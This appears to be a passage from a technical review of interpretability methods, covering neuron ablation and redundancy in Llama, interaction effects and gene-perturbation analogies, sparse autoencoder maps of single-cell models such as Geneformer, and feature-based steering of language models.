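### Silencing most of a layer

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the six-neuron "an" module was sufficient by setting about 86,000 other neurons to zero. No prompt would put Llama-3.1-8B in that state. MLPs may add much the same background to the residual stream on every prompt, which later layers come to depend on. Each later component also rescales the stream according to the stream's size, so deleting large contributions changes the strength of everything that remains.

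This distortion affects the three tests differently. The necessity test distorts the model least because it removes only a module's own neurons. The sufficiency test distorts it heavily, but mostly in ways that make the test harder to pass, so a pass is convincing. A failure might mean only that the model needed its usual background activity. The layer necessity test is the least reliable, because a large change could mean either that the layers were computing something for this prompt or just that removing them stopped the model from working.

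Shilov and colleagues reduced the distortion from silencing neurons by keeping the "always on" neurons, which rank among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Setting the silenced neurons to their mean activations instead of zero would restore more of the background activity. If the same modules passed the test with either method, the distortion would be less of a concern.

### Six neurons that cover for one another

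When a researcher removes two units together, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

J = c(1, 2) − c(1) − c(2)

where c is the damage done by a removal. These are the simplest cases:

| Arrangement | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough (redundancy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
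| Both units are needed (synergy) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the "an" module on 100 prompts that it had already explained. They kept the other MLP neurons in its six layers at zero throughout, except for the "always on" ones. With all six neurons present, the mean KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.06. (L14:11888 is neuron 11,888 in layer 14.)

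| Neurons removed | Mean KL | Rise from 0.06 | Sum of the separate rises | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.01 | | |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 | 0.59 | At most 0.02 | At least 0.57 |
| Those two and L12:14182 | 2.20 | 2.14 | At most 0.03 | At least 2.11 |
| All six | 4.56 | 4.50 | At most 0.06 | At least 4.44 |

A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Yet L14:11888 on its own keeps the divergence down to 0.68, so it produces most of the group's effect when the others are absent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests that a component with a backup can usually still be detected, because removing it produces perhaps 0.3 of its full effect, but here removing any single neuron has almost no effect.

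Testing pairs would not be enough either. No other pair did more damage than L14:11888 and L5:3846 (0.59), so pairs can explain at most 3 × 0.59 = 1.77 of the 2.14 rise from removing all three neurons. The remaining rise, at least 0.37, appears only when all three are removed together.

By contrast, in the module that copies a filename from earlier in the text, removing one of the seven neurons, L23:6134, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single removals are therefore good for finding bottlenecks, but when a removal has little effect, the neuron may be unimportant or other neurons may substitute for it.

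### Votes or backups

Shilov and colleagues call the "an" pattern "redundant voting". The numbers fit a very literal version of this, in which each neuron adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a vowel, whatever the others do. (The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability that the next word begins with a vowel divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If the total is s, and the original model was almost certain of a vowel, then

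KL ≈ 0.06 + ln(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose s is −4.5 without any of the six neurons. L14:11888 adds 4.6, L5:3846 adds 4.5, L12:14182 adds 2.2, and the other three add 2.5 between them.

| Neurons present | s | KL from the formula | Reported KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 9.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All but L14:11888 | 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Only L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.2 | 0.17 | About 0.2 |
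| Only L14:11888 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| None | −4.5 | 4.57 | 4.56 |

Most of the agreement is expected, since these votes come from the reported results. But the fit did not use the second and fourth rows, and they match too. The calculation is rough because the reported values are averages over 100 prompts.

On this account, the module has more neurons supporting its output than it needs, so removing one causes no detectable change in KL divergence, even though no other neuron compensates for the loss. The interaction is large when measured in KL divergence and zero when measured in log-odds, so a claim that two units interact is incomplete unless it includes the measure used.

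The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each unit one score by averaging the effect of adding it over every order in which the units could be added. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies it to units in deep networks. If the other four "an" neurons stay in place, removing either L14:11888 or L5:3846 has almost no effect, but then removing the other has an effect of about 0.58. Averaging over the two orders gives each neuron about 0.29. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this kind of redundancy to an orchestra, where the other strings can cover for one missing player but nobody can cover for the whole section.

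Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every subset of units. Six units have 64 subsets, but 128 units have about 3 × 10³⁸, so researchers have to sample. *AtP* (2024) describes a related shortcut that estimates each unit's separate effect by ablating random groups. The estimate is unbiased only if the units do not interact, so it is a poor choice for finding redundancy.

### Pairs of genes

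Biologists have long had the same difficulty with gene knockouts. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* notes that altering one gene often has little visible effect, possibly because the cell has a duplicate gene, an alternative pathway or another gene with an overlapping function. In the extreme case, called synthetic lethality, a cell can lose either of two genes and survive, but dies if it loses both. Some cancer drugs exploit this by blocking a repair protein that tumour cells with a particular mutation need to survive but healthy cells don't.

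The choice of scale matters in genetics as well. If one mutation reduces a cell's growth to 0.9 of the normal rate and another reduces it to 0.8, adding the losses predicts 0.70 for the double mutant, while multiplying the rates predicts 0.72. A measured rate of 0.72 therefore counts as an interaction under the additive rule but not under the multiplicative one.

Perturb-seq tests many perturbations in one experiment. Biologists alter different genes in different cells of a mixed population, then sequence each cell's RNA to identify the altered genes and see how thousands of others responded. In some screens, they alter two genes in the same cell. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) defines the interaction as the difference between the pair's total effect and the sum of the single-gene effects. The interaction was large in both of the study's gene-pair datasets,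 equal to 68% of the total effect in one and 104% on average in the other.

Despite this, none of the neural networks Gao tested consistently predicted the effects of unseen gene pairs better than adding the two single-gene effects. In the first dataset, the addition rule had an average error of 0.0142. GEARS, a model designed for this task, had an error of 0.0336 and did worse than the addition rule in all 75 comparisons. The interactions were real, but the models had not learned to predict them, so biologists still need to measure the pairs they care about.

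A similar screen of a language model would ablate many pairs of units and record the activation of every later unit as well as the model's output. It would need no sequencing, because the researcher already knows which units were ablated. Testing all 8,128 pairs in a module of 128 neurons is manageable, but testing all 105 billion pairs in Llama-3.1-8B is not, so module finding could select the candidates for a screen.

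### Interaction in activation patching

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising and denoising can give different answers because a unit interacts with the rest of the model. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Restoring head L9H9 in a run on unrelated names raised this difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so most of the head's effect disappears when the rest of the model is working normally.

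L9H9 ranks first of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising underrates other heads. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name are all in the top 26 by noising, but eight of them drop out of the top 26 by denoising, because restoring one has little effect while the heads that work with it are still corrupted.

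The size of the problem depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how much the second prompt changes the unit, how much it changes everything that bypasses the unit, and how nonlinear the later computation is. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the two rankings in GPT-2 Small had a correlation of 0.996. With unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

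Removing more heads can do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is present but favour the wrong name when it is absent. A negative interaction can therefore have causes other than synergy.

A low score by noising doesn't show which component is the substitute, either. Three of the four backup heads had nearly the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were present, so they were not specifically backing those heads up. Another head, L10H2, did behave like a backup, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were removed. These effects are measured in logits, so the rise can't come from the saturation that could explain the "an" results.

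One response is to score whole sets of heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks sets by how well they pass both removal and recovery tests, so a set's score includes interactions among its heads. However, the study's comparison with single-head ranking changed both the scoring and the search, so it can't show which change made the difference.

### Learning interactions from experiments

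Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested whether a program could discover interactions between components in an artificial network where those interactions were already known. The network had 24 components and was much simpler than a language model. It contained three redundant pairs, three synergistic pairs, and components in other roles. In each of 20 versions of the network, the program disabled every component separately and 56 of the 276 possible pairs, tried eight substitutions, and then predicted the effects of experiments it had not run.

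Average precision is 1 if all the true pairs come at the top of the program's list. For redundancy, the program scored 0.541, compared with 0.011 for a baseline that assumed effects add up. The baseline did no better than chance, since only three of the 276 pairs (1.1%) were truly redundant, but 0.541 is still a strong result. For synergy, the program scored only 0.016, and the difference from the baseline was not statistically significant. The program also got the sign of the interaction wrong for most synergistic pairs.

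A researcher who misses the synergy between two components still knows that both matter, because removing either one does damage. Missing redundancy can lead the researcher to discard both components, because removing just one has little effect while the other remains.

Simple addition again did well across all the held-out pairs, with an average error of 0.004 compared with 0.027 for the program, because most pairs hardly interacted. On held-out cases chosen for their interactions, the program did better, with an error of 0.028 compared with 0.054 for addition. An average over random pairs can therefore hide the failures that matter most for finding backups.

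### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Even a perfectly clean removal can lead to a false explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their findings. They simulated all 3,510 transistors and forced each one in turn to stay on. They counted a game as broken if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

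| Effect on *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One game broken | 186 |
| Two games broken | 200 |
| All three broken | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511.)

None of the 186 transistors is dedicated to Donkey Kong. The chip's transistors form general parts, such as circuits that add two numbers, and one game may need a part that the other two do not use while starting up. Jonas and Kording conclude that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could make the chip perform one operation at a time. They also tried other methods, including measures of which signals predict later ones, and found real structure but nothing close to an engineer's understanding.

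One precedent for the idea is *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, which describes a fictional researcher who studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. The researcher correctly maps which parts are necessary for which functions but doesn't learn how a computer works.

Most of the responses to the chip study seem to have come from blogs and the press. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post, questions the idea behind large brain projects that the brain works like a supercomputer. Another blogger, quoted in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works* (2016), wrote that an early version of the study had prompted some soul-searching about the aims of cognitive neuroscience. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, calls the paper controversial. Jonas and Kording accept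 that brains differ greatly from processors, but argue that the chip should have been easier to understand because it is smaller, deterministic and completely accessible.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned every node and link in a small network that played an arcade game. They compared single lesions with simultaneous ones because functions often depend on several parts acting together.

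Language models allow the kind of control that Jonas and Kording wanted, because researchers can write prompts that isolate one task and test a removal on millions of other prompts. Almost all the prompts that the "an" module explained ended in "an", which would be very unlikely if its neurons were general-purpose parts. Shilov and colleagues give no similar breakdown for the copying module, so many other tasks could also depend on its critical neuron.

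## A check against known gene regulation

Jonas and Kording could check their results against the known design of their chip, but no such reference exists for a language model. Models trained on gene expression have a partial one, because biologists have worked out some of the underlying regulatory network by experiment.

### Transformers that read cells

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on roughly 30 million human cells. Their input is the RNA measured in one cell, with genes as the tokens. Geneformer reads a list of the cell's genes ranked by relative expression (*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*), while scGPT reads each gene together with its expression level. Both learn by predicting hidden genes or expression values from the rest of the cell's data.

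In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's developer credits it with a "fundamental understanding of gene network dynamics". If that is right, a correct map of the model should link transcription factors to the genes they regulate, and when biologists suppress a factor in real cells, the features that change should be ones concerned with its targets. Researchers can test this with TRRUST, a database of factor–target pairs collected from published experiments, and with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), in which biologists suppress a chosen gene in living cells and measure how the other genes respond.

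### An atlas of 107,000 features

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer of both models. The version of Geneformer has 316 million parameters, so it is small by the standards of language models. The Geneformer autoencoders learned from 2,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT ones from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. (The paper presents this as the first systematic use of the method on such models, but *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) cites two earlier studies from 2025.)

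| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features in use, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average variance explained | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Features with a biological annotation | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Modules, all layers | 141 | 76 |
| Median specificity of ablations | 2.36 | 0.98 |

Kendiukhov counted a feature as annotated if the 20 genes that activated it most overlapped with any known gene set more than chance would predict. The gene sets came from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulation. In Geneformer, the share of annotated features fell from 59% in the first layer to 45% in layer 8, then rose to 56% by layer 11. Features in early layers tended to match molecular processes such as DNA replication, while those in layer 11 matched broader programs such as cell differentiation.

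The paper also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. This figure would have been high whatever the result, because Kendiukhov compared the features with only the top 50 directions in each layer, or 900 in total. Even if every direction had matched a different feature, 98.9% of the features would have counted as invisible.

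To find modules, Kendiukhov linked features whose pointwise mutual information was higher than in shuffled data, then ran the Leiden algorithm on each layer separately. Geneformer had 6 to 12 modules per layer and scGPT had 5 to 7. The totals of 141 and 76 add up all the layers, so a theme that appears in several layers is counted several times. The six modules in Geneformer's first layer concern the cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control and the cell's skeleton. These themes are sensible, but a Geneformer module contains almost 600 features on average, so it is more like a broad topic than a circuit such as the six-neuron "an" module. Kendiukhov acknowledges that with so few modules, two features are very likely to share one.

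Between 97.4% and 99.8% of Geneformer's features had at least one strong partner in a later layer, meaning that the two were active together more than eight times as often as expected by chance. This standard is loose because every feature has thousands of potential partners and pointwise mutual information, the measure used, tends to be higher for rare features.

Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and divided the effect on genes in the feature's annotation by the effect on all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. It was above 2 for 30 of the 50 features and above 10 for six. The highest, 114.5, came from dividing a change of 0.208 by one of about 0.002, so it mostly reflects the tiny denominator. Some specificity was built in, because a feature's annotation comes from the genes on which it is most active, and zeroing it makes no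 direct change where it is inactive. In scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature reached 2. But Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' expression levels and had to set every gene to 1, so the scGPT result is hard to interpret.

### Three of 48 transcription factors

The atlas's most important test used CRISPRi data for 100 suppressed genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. For each gene, Kendiukhov ran 20 of the altered K562 cells through Geneformer and recorded which layer-11 features differed from those in normal cells. Suppression changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, and an average of 2.54 features per gene. Kendiukhov then checked whether the top genes of the features that responded to each transcription factor's suppression included more of that factor's known targets than expected by chance.

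They did for only three of the 48 factors, or 6.2%. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the standard for success. If the check had a false-positive rate of 5% per factor, chance alone would produce two or three successes.

K562 cells use a limited range of transcription factors, so Kendiukhov retrained the autoencoders on a mixture of K562 and the immune, kidney and lung cells. The score rose to five of 48 (10.4%), but the five included none of the original three. This looks more like noise than evidence of a small set of factors that Geneformer represents well. The control is too narrow to support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself, because it changed only the autoencoders' training data. The number of active features, the 20 cells per gene and the reliance on TRRUST stayed the same.

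### Attention as a map of regulation

Other researchers look for regulation in attention weights, on the theory that a gene's position will attend to the genes that regulate it. Kendiukhov tested this theory in a February 2026 preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, using 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. The July journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), adds controls and drops the claim about co-expression from its title.

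The main test asks whether the attention between a suppressed gene and each other gene predicts which genes will change. The baselines were the correlation between the two genes' expression and three simple properties of the responding gene: its average expression, its variance, and how often the measurement fails to detect it. These are the AUROC scores for Geneformer in K562 and in RPE1, a line of retinal cells:

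| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to the three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The gene properties give the same ranking whichever gene the experimenters suppressed, so they contain no information about which genes regulate which. They still easily outperform attention and correlation, because a highly variable gene is likely to show a detectable change after almost any disturbance. Adding attention to these properties doesn't improve the predictions in either cell line. Attention therefore seems to beat correlation in RPE1 because it tracks these properties more closely. In a K562 experiment that activated genes instead of suppressing them, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

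An insensitive test could also produce a null result like this, and Kendiukhov acknowledged in the preprint that the study had no decisive positive control. The journal version includes a simulation of cells with a known network of 300 genes. Adding scores for pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, so the test can detect regulation. However, the simulated problem was easier than the real one because all the genes had equal variance, which removed the strongest rival predictor.

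The ablations are less convincing. Removing the 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads that best matched TRRUST left the K562 score at 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov infers that the apparently regulatory heads have no special causal role. But 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, and the match with TRRUST is strongest in the late layers. If Kendiukhov scored the ablations at layer 13, removing heads in later layers could not have changed the score, since later layers don't affect earlier ones. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. A later experiment on scGPT measured the match with TRRUST instead. Removing the 20 best-matching heads lowered it by 0.039 to 0.101, depending on the tissue, and removing 20 random heads lowered it by 0.063 to 0.077. Neither consistently had the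 larger effect.

"Co-expression" may also be the wrong name for what attention contains. In K562, attention recovered TRRUST pairs with an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.54 after Kendiukhov removed the influence of gene properties. When another analysis controlled for the correlation between the two genes, 97% of the TRRUST signal remained. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from properties of single genes, though some may reflect regulation. For nine transcription factors with at least four testable targets, attention in Geneformer's last layer ranked known targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.672, and all nine scored above chance. Gene properties could account for part of this result too.

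### The model, the map or the database

The simplest explanation for these poor results is that the models did not learn gene regulation. Training rewards a model for using any gene that helps predict a hidden one, even if the two only share a regulator. *Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer* (2026) calls this reliance on statistical association a central limitation of existing models, and proposes building known links between transcription factors and their target genes into the attention layers.

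Using associations between genes can even make predictions worse. GEARS, one of the models Gao tested on unseen gene pairs, uses a graph of co-expressed genes. Removing that graph cut the model's average error by about a third, but the error was still higher than the addition rule's.

The attention study gives this explanation some support. Its main test uses measured responses to gene knockdowns, so gaps in TRRUST cannot explain why attention adds nothing. However, the test only rules out useful information about those responses in the attention weights. The model might store regulatory links elsewhere, and a real link may produce little change after a knockdown if the cell compensates.

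Poor predictions can also arise outside the pretrained model. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies STATE, a system that predicts the effects of suppressing a gene. An encoder represents normal cells, and a decoder combines this representation with an identifier for the suppressed gene. The researchers tried three encoders, including scGPT, on four cell lines and measured the correlation between predicted and observed changes in expression.

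| Predictor | All held-out genes | Genes with unfamiliar effects |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT with the STATE decoder | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| Linear regression on the decoder's inputs | 0.367 | 0.140 |
| Average response in the training data | 0.257 | 0.073 |

For every encoder, accuracy fell steadily as a gene's effect became less like any in the training data. The system predicted the effect of suppressing *RPL6* well because the training data included similar genes that also encode parts of the ribosome. It did poorly on *SNAPC5*, which had no close match. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the decoder's first attention layer, which adds nearly the same vector to every cell. Restricting that layer's output to between 4 and 32 directions, fixed in advance from the training data, left average accuracy unchanged.

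A failure by STATE is therefore weak evidence that scGPT contains no information about regulation, and no evidence that such information is present but hidden. The encoder receives only normal cells, so the experiment doesn't test what it represents about the suppressed gene's targets. Linear regression, which bypasses the decoder, also predicts unfamiliar effects poorly.

A second possibility is that the models learned some regulation and the maps missed it. The Geneformer autoencoders leave about 18% of the variance unexplained, and regulatory information could be in that remainder or spread over many features. Kendiukhov ablated features only one at a time, which would also have missed the "an" neurons in Llama. One way to look for missed information is to train a classifier on the model's internal representations. *Prediction of gene regulatory connections with joint single-cell foundation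 models* does this with Geneformer and two similar models, but its system also uses a second network that processes a graph of genes. A good score could therefore come from the graph or the classifier's training, unless the same classifier did worse without Geneformer.

The third possibility is that the maps capture real regulation that the database is missing. Suppose a factor regulates 200 genes and TRRUST lists ten of them. A feature whose top 20 genes were all real targets would contain one listed target on average, and about a third of such features would contain none. Such a feature could easily fail the atlas's test, so 6.2% is not a reliable estimate of how much regulation Geneformer represents.

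There is some direct evidence that the choice of database matters. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated 120 Geneformer features, recorded how later features changed, and converted the results into gene pairs using each feature's top genes. These pairs were only 1.12 times as common in TRRUST as expected by chance, but 2.06 times as common in data from ChIP-seq, a technique that finds where transcription factors bind to DNA. Co-expression explained less than 1% of the variation in the strength of the traced connections, which is further evidence that these models don't simply copy a correlation table.

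But ChIP-seq has the opposite fault. It links 37.5% of all possible factor–gene pairs, and a factor can bind near a gene without changing its expression. The comparison also included genes that are silent in K562 cells, whereas the model's input contains mostly active ones. If factors bind more often near active genes, some of the enrichment comes from that difference in binding and not from the model.

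Kendiukhov finds a further sign of regulation in the CRISPRi data. For pairs with ChIP-seq support, the traced connections predicted the direction of change in K562 0.89 percentage points better than chance, compared with 0.03 points for other pairs. But there are only 3,545 supported pairs, so the sampling error is about 0.84 points, nearly as large as the effect. The result in RPE1 is similar, at 1.03 points with an error of about 0.7. An incomplete database can explain part of the atlas's low score, but replacing the database has not yet revealed a clear regulatory network.

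### From cells to language models

All these checks test the model and the map together. If Geneformer learned only associations, even a perfect map of it would fail these checks. The poor match with known regulation is therefore weak evidence against circuit mapping in language models, where researchers usually make claims about the model's own computation and can test them by ablating parts of the model. The mismatch is more relevant when someone uses a map as evidence about the outside world, for example by inferring the causes of a disease from the features of a medical model.

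The atlas also gives reason to be cautious about labels. It had sensible annotations, coherent modules and ablations with specific effects, but none of these predicted its performance on the CRISPRi test. Researchers offer roughly the same evidence for feature maps of language models. Selecting features that are easy to label makes a map look even better. In Kendiukhov's circuit tracing, 52.4% of the connections from well-annotated features led to features with a shared annotation. When the starting features were chosen at random, 21.5% to 26.3% did, compared with 8.5% expected by chance.

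Gene variance was a successful predictor, which suggests a similar baseline for language models. A researcher who uses a circuit map to predict which neurons will change after an ablation should compare it with a list of the neurons that vary most across ordinary prompts. If the map predicts no better than the list, its edges don't improve the prediction.

A cleaner check of the mapping methods would use a transformer trained on simulated cells, including cells with suppressed genes. Researchers would know the whole simulated network, so the database of regulatory links would be complete. They could first confirm that the model uses these links to predict the effects of new knockdowns, then test whether a map of its features recovers the links. Since the model would already be known to use them, any failure to recover them would be due to the map.

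## Using a network map to change what a model does

Even an incomplete map may show a developer which units to change to steer a model. Steering changes a model's behaviour by setting, adding or removing internal activity while the model runs. Researchers may use it to switch one output, for instance from "Austin" to "Sacramento"; to shift a general behaviour, such as the topics a model brings up or the cues a classifier relies on; or to guarantee a behaviour, such as answering in Chinese whatever the prompt. A method can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the others, since a change that works on one prompt may not work on the next, and a method that works 90% of the time still doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

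### Switching one answer

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with features for "California" and for other places. The swaps needed a much stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state. The researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the California swap on Gemma-2-2B in *circuit-tracer*, their paper on the open-source tracing library. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4, set the "California" features to ten times their original value, and confined the changes to layers 16 to 21.

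| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | Below 3.6% | 11.2% |

The swap worked, but the model gave "Sacramento" a lower probability than it had given "Austin". "San" is probably the start of "San Francisco" or another Californian city's name, so the "California" features seem to have made other cities in the state more likely outputs, as well as its capital.

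In a second demonstration, the model had to continue a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. It normally wrote "baloncesto en la NBA". When the "Spanish" features were set to −2 times their usual values at every position, it switched to English and wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics", though "basket" is not quite the right word.

Where researchers intervene can matter as much as which feature they choose. In the rhyming poem, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at one token after another. The intervention changed the final word only when applied at the line break, where the model had made its plan. Testing the same features only at other tokens would have wrongly suggested that they had no effect.

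Activity alone is also a poor guide to which feature to change. A May 2026 update on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, describes two features that are active on the same token in similar layers. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The update proposes telling such features apart by the later features they connect to, which a graph's edges show.

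Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", so they don't indicate how often a swap would work on randomly chosen prompts.

### Removing an unwanted cue

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to change how a classifier behaves on a whole class of inputs. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so the classifier could get every training example right by learning gender instead of profession. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

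The researchers looked for the sparse autoencoder features that most affected the classifier. A feature's effect is

effect = m(feature set to zero) − m(normal run)

where m is the classifier's error. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for each feature, so they estimated it from derivatives.

A single derivative can miss the effect of a large change, so Marks and colleagues averaged the slopes at ten points between the normal activation and zero. Suppose a feature's activation is 4, and m falls by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2 and then stays level. The slope at 4 is zero, but about half of the ten slopes are −1, so their average is about −0.5. Multiplying that by the change in activation, −4, gives about 2, and the true effect is 2.

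The resulting circuit had 67 features. The researchers read the texts on which each feature was most active and looked at the tokens it promoted. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, a method they call SHIFT.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
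| SHIFT, then retraining on the one-sided data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. SHIFT brought the classifier close to that and made it much better at identifying professions. After retraining, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, which a developer may not have.

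The poor result for neurons is weak evidence, because Marks and colleagues count any single coordinate of the model's vectors as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream. They did not test how well SHIFT would work with MLP neurons alone.

This is the best evidence in this section for a useful edit, but it comes from a tiny model choosing between two professions. The researchers also built the data and knew that gender was the unwanted cue, so the experiment does not show how reliably a person would notice an unexpected one. They used the circuit mainly as a short list of features and judged each by its meaning and its effect on the output, not by its edges, so a simple ranking of influential features might have worked as well.

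### Following a topic through the layers

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) give edges a larger role in the flow graphs of *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. Working mainly on Gemma 2 2B, they take a feature in the residual stream after one layer and look for the features with the most similar directions in the stream before that layer, the layer's MLP output and its attention output.

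| Similar feature in the earlier stream? | Similar feature in the MLP or attention output? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The feature carried over unchanged |
| Yes | Yes | The layer processed an existing feature |
| No | Yes | The layer created the feature |
| No | No | Similarity does not explain it |

Linking the best matches from layer to layer gives the flow graph. The calculation needs no text, because it compares only the directions stored in the trained dictionaries.

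Laptev and colleagues tested the links by removing a feature's predecessor and checking whether the feature itself switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five closest, although the two methods did about equally well for predecessors in MLP and attention outputs. The links therefore contain some causal information.

For steering, they amplify or suppress the matched features at several layers at once. An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose a topic has a strength of 4 after layer 10, and the MLPs in layers 11 to 14 each add 1, bringing it to 8 after layer 14. Removing the topic only after layer 10 leaves a strength of 4 if those MLPs still write it. Removing it only after layer 14 clears it from the stream at that point, but the layers in between have already used it. Removing it after every layer from 10 to 14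 avoids both problems.

Laptev and colleagues report that this kind of steering gave them targeted control over the themes of generated text, and that using several features at once can improve its quality. But an edge in a flow graph joins features that point in similar directions, so the graph mostly follows one topic through the model. The graph can help a developer suppress that topic, but it can't show which other features caused the model to produce text about it.

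### Prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a poem about baseball can simply ask for one. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on tasks of this kind. The model responds to ordinary instructions, such as "Write a poem", while each method tries to make it include a given concept. GPT-4o then rates every response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

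score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Applying a feature too weakly leaves the concept out of the text, and applying it too strongly ruins the text, so either can score 0.

Even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders on this benchmark. Prompting was much more effective than steering with sparse autoencoder features or using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the model's weights.

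Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrated sparse autoencoders by using badly chosen and badly labelled features. They selected features of a larger Gemma 2 model using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts. A feature matched the tag "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and few others. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that scored poorly on a measure of steering ability, then kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas *AxBench* used the same strength for all.

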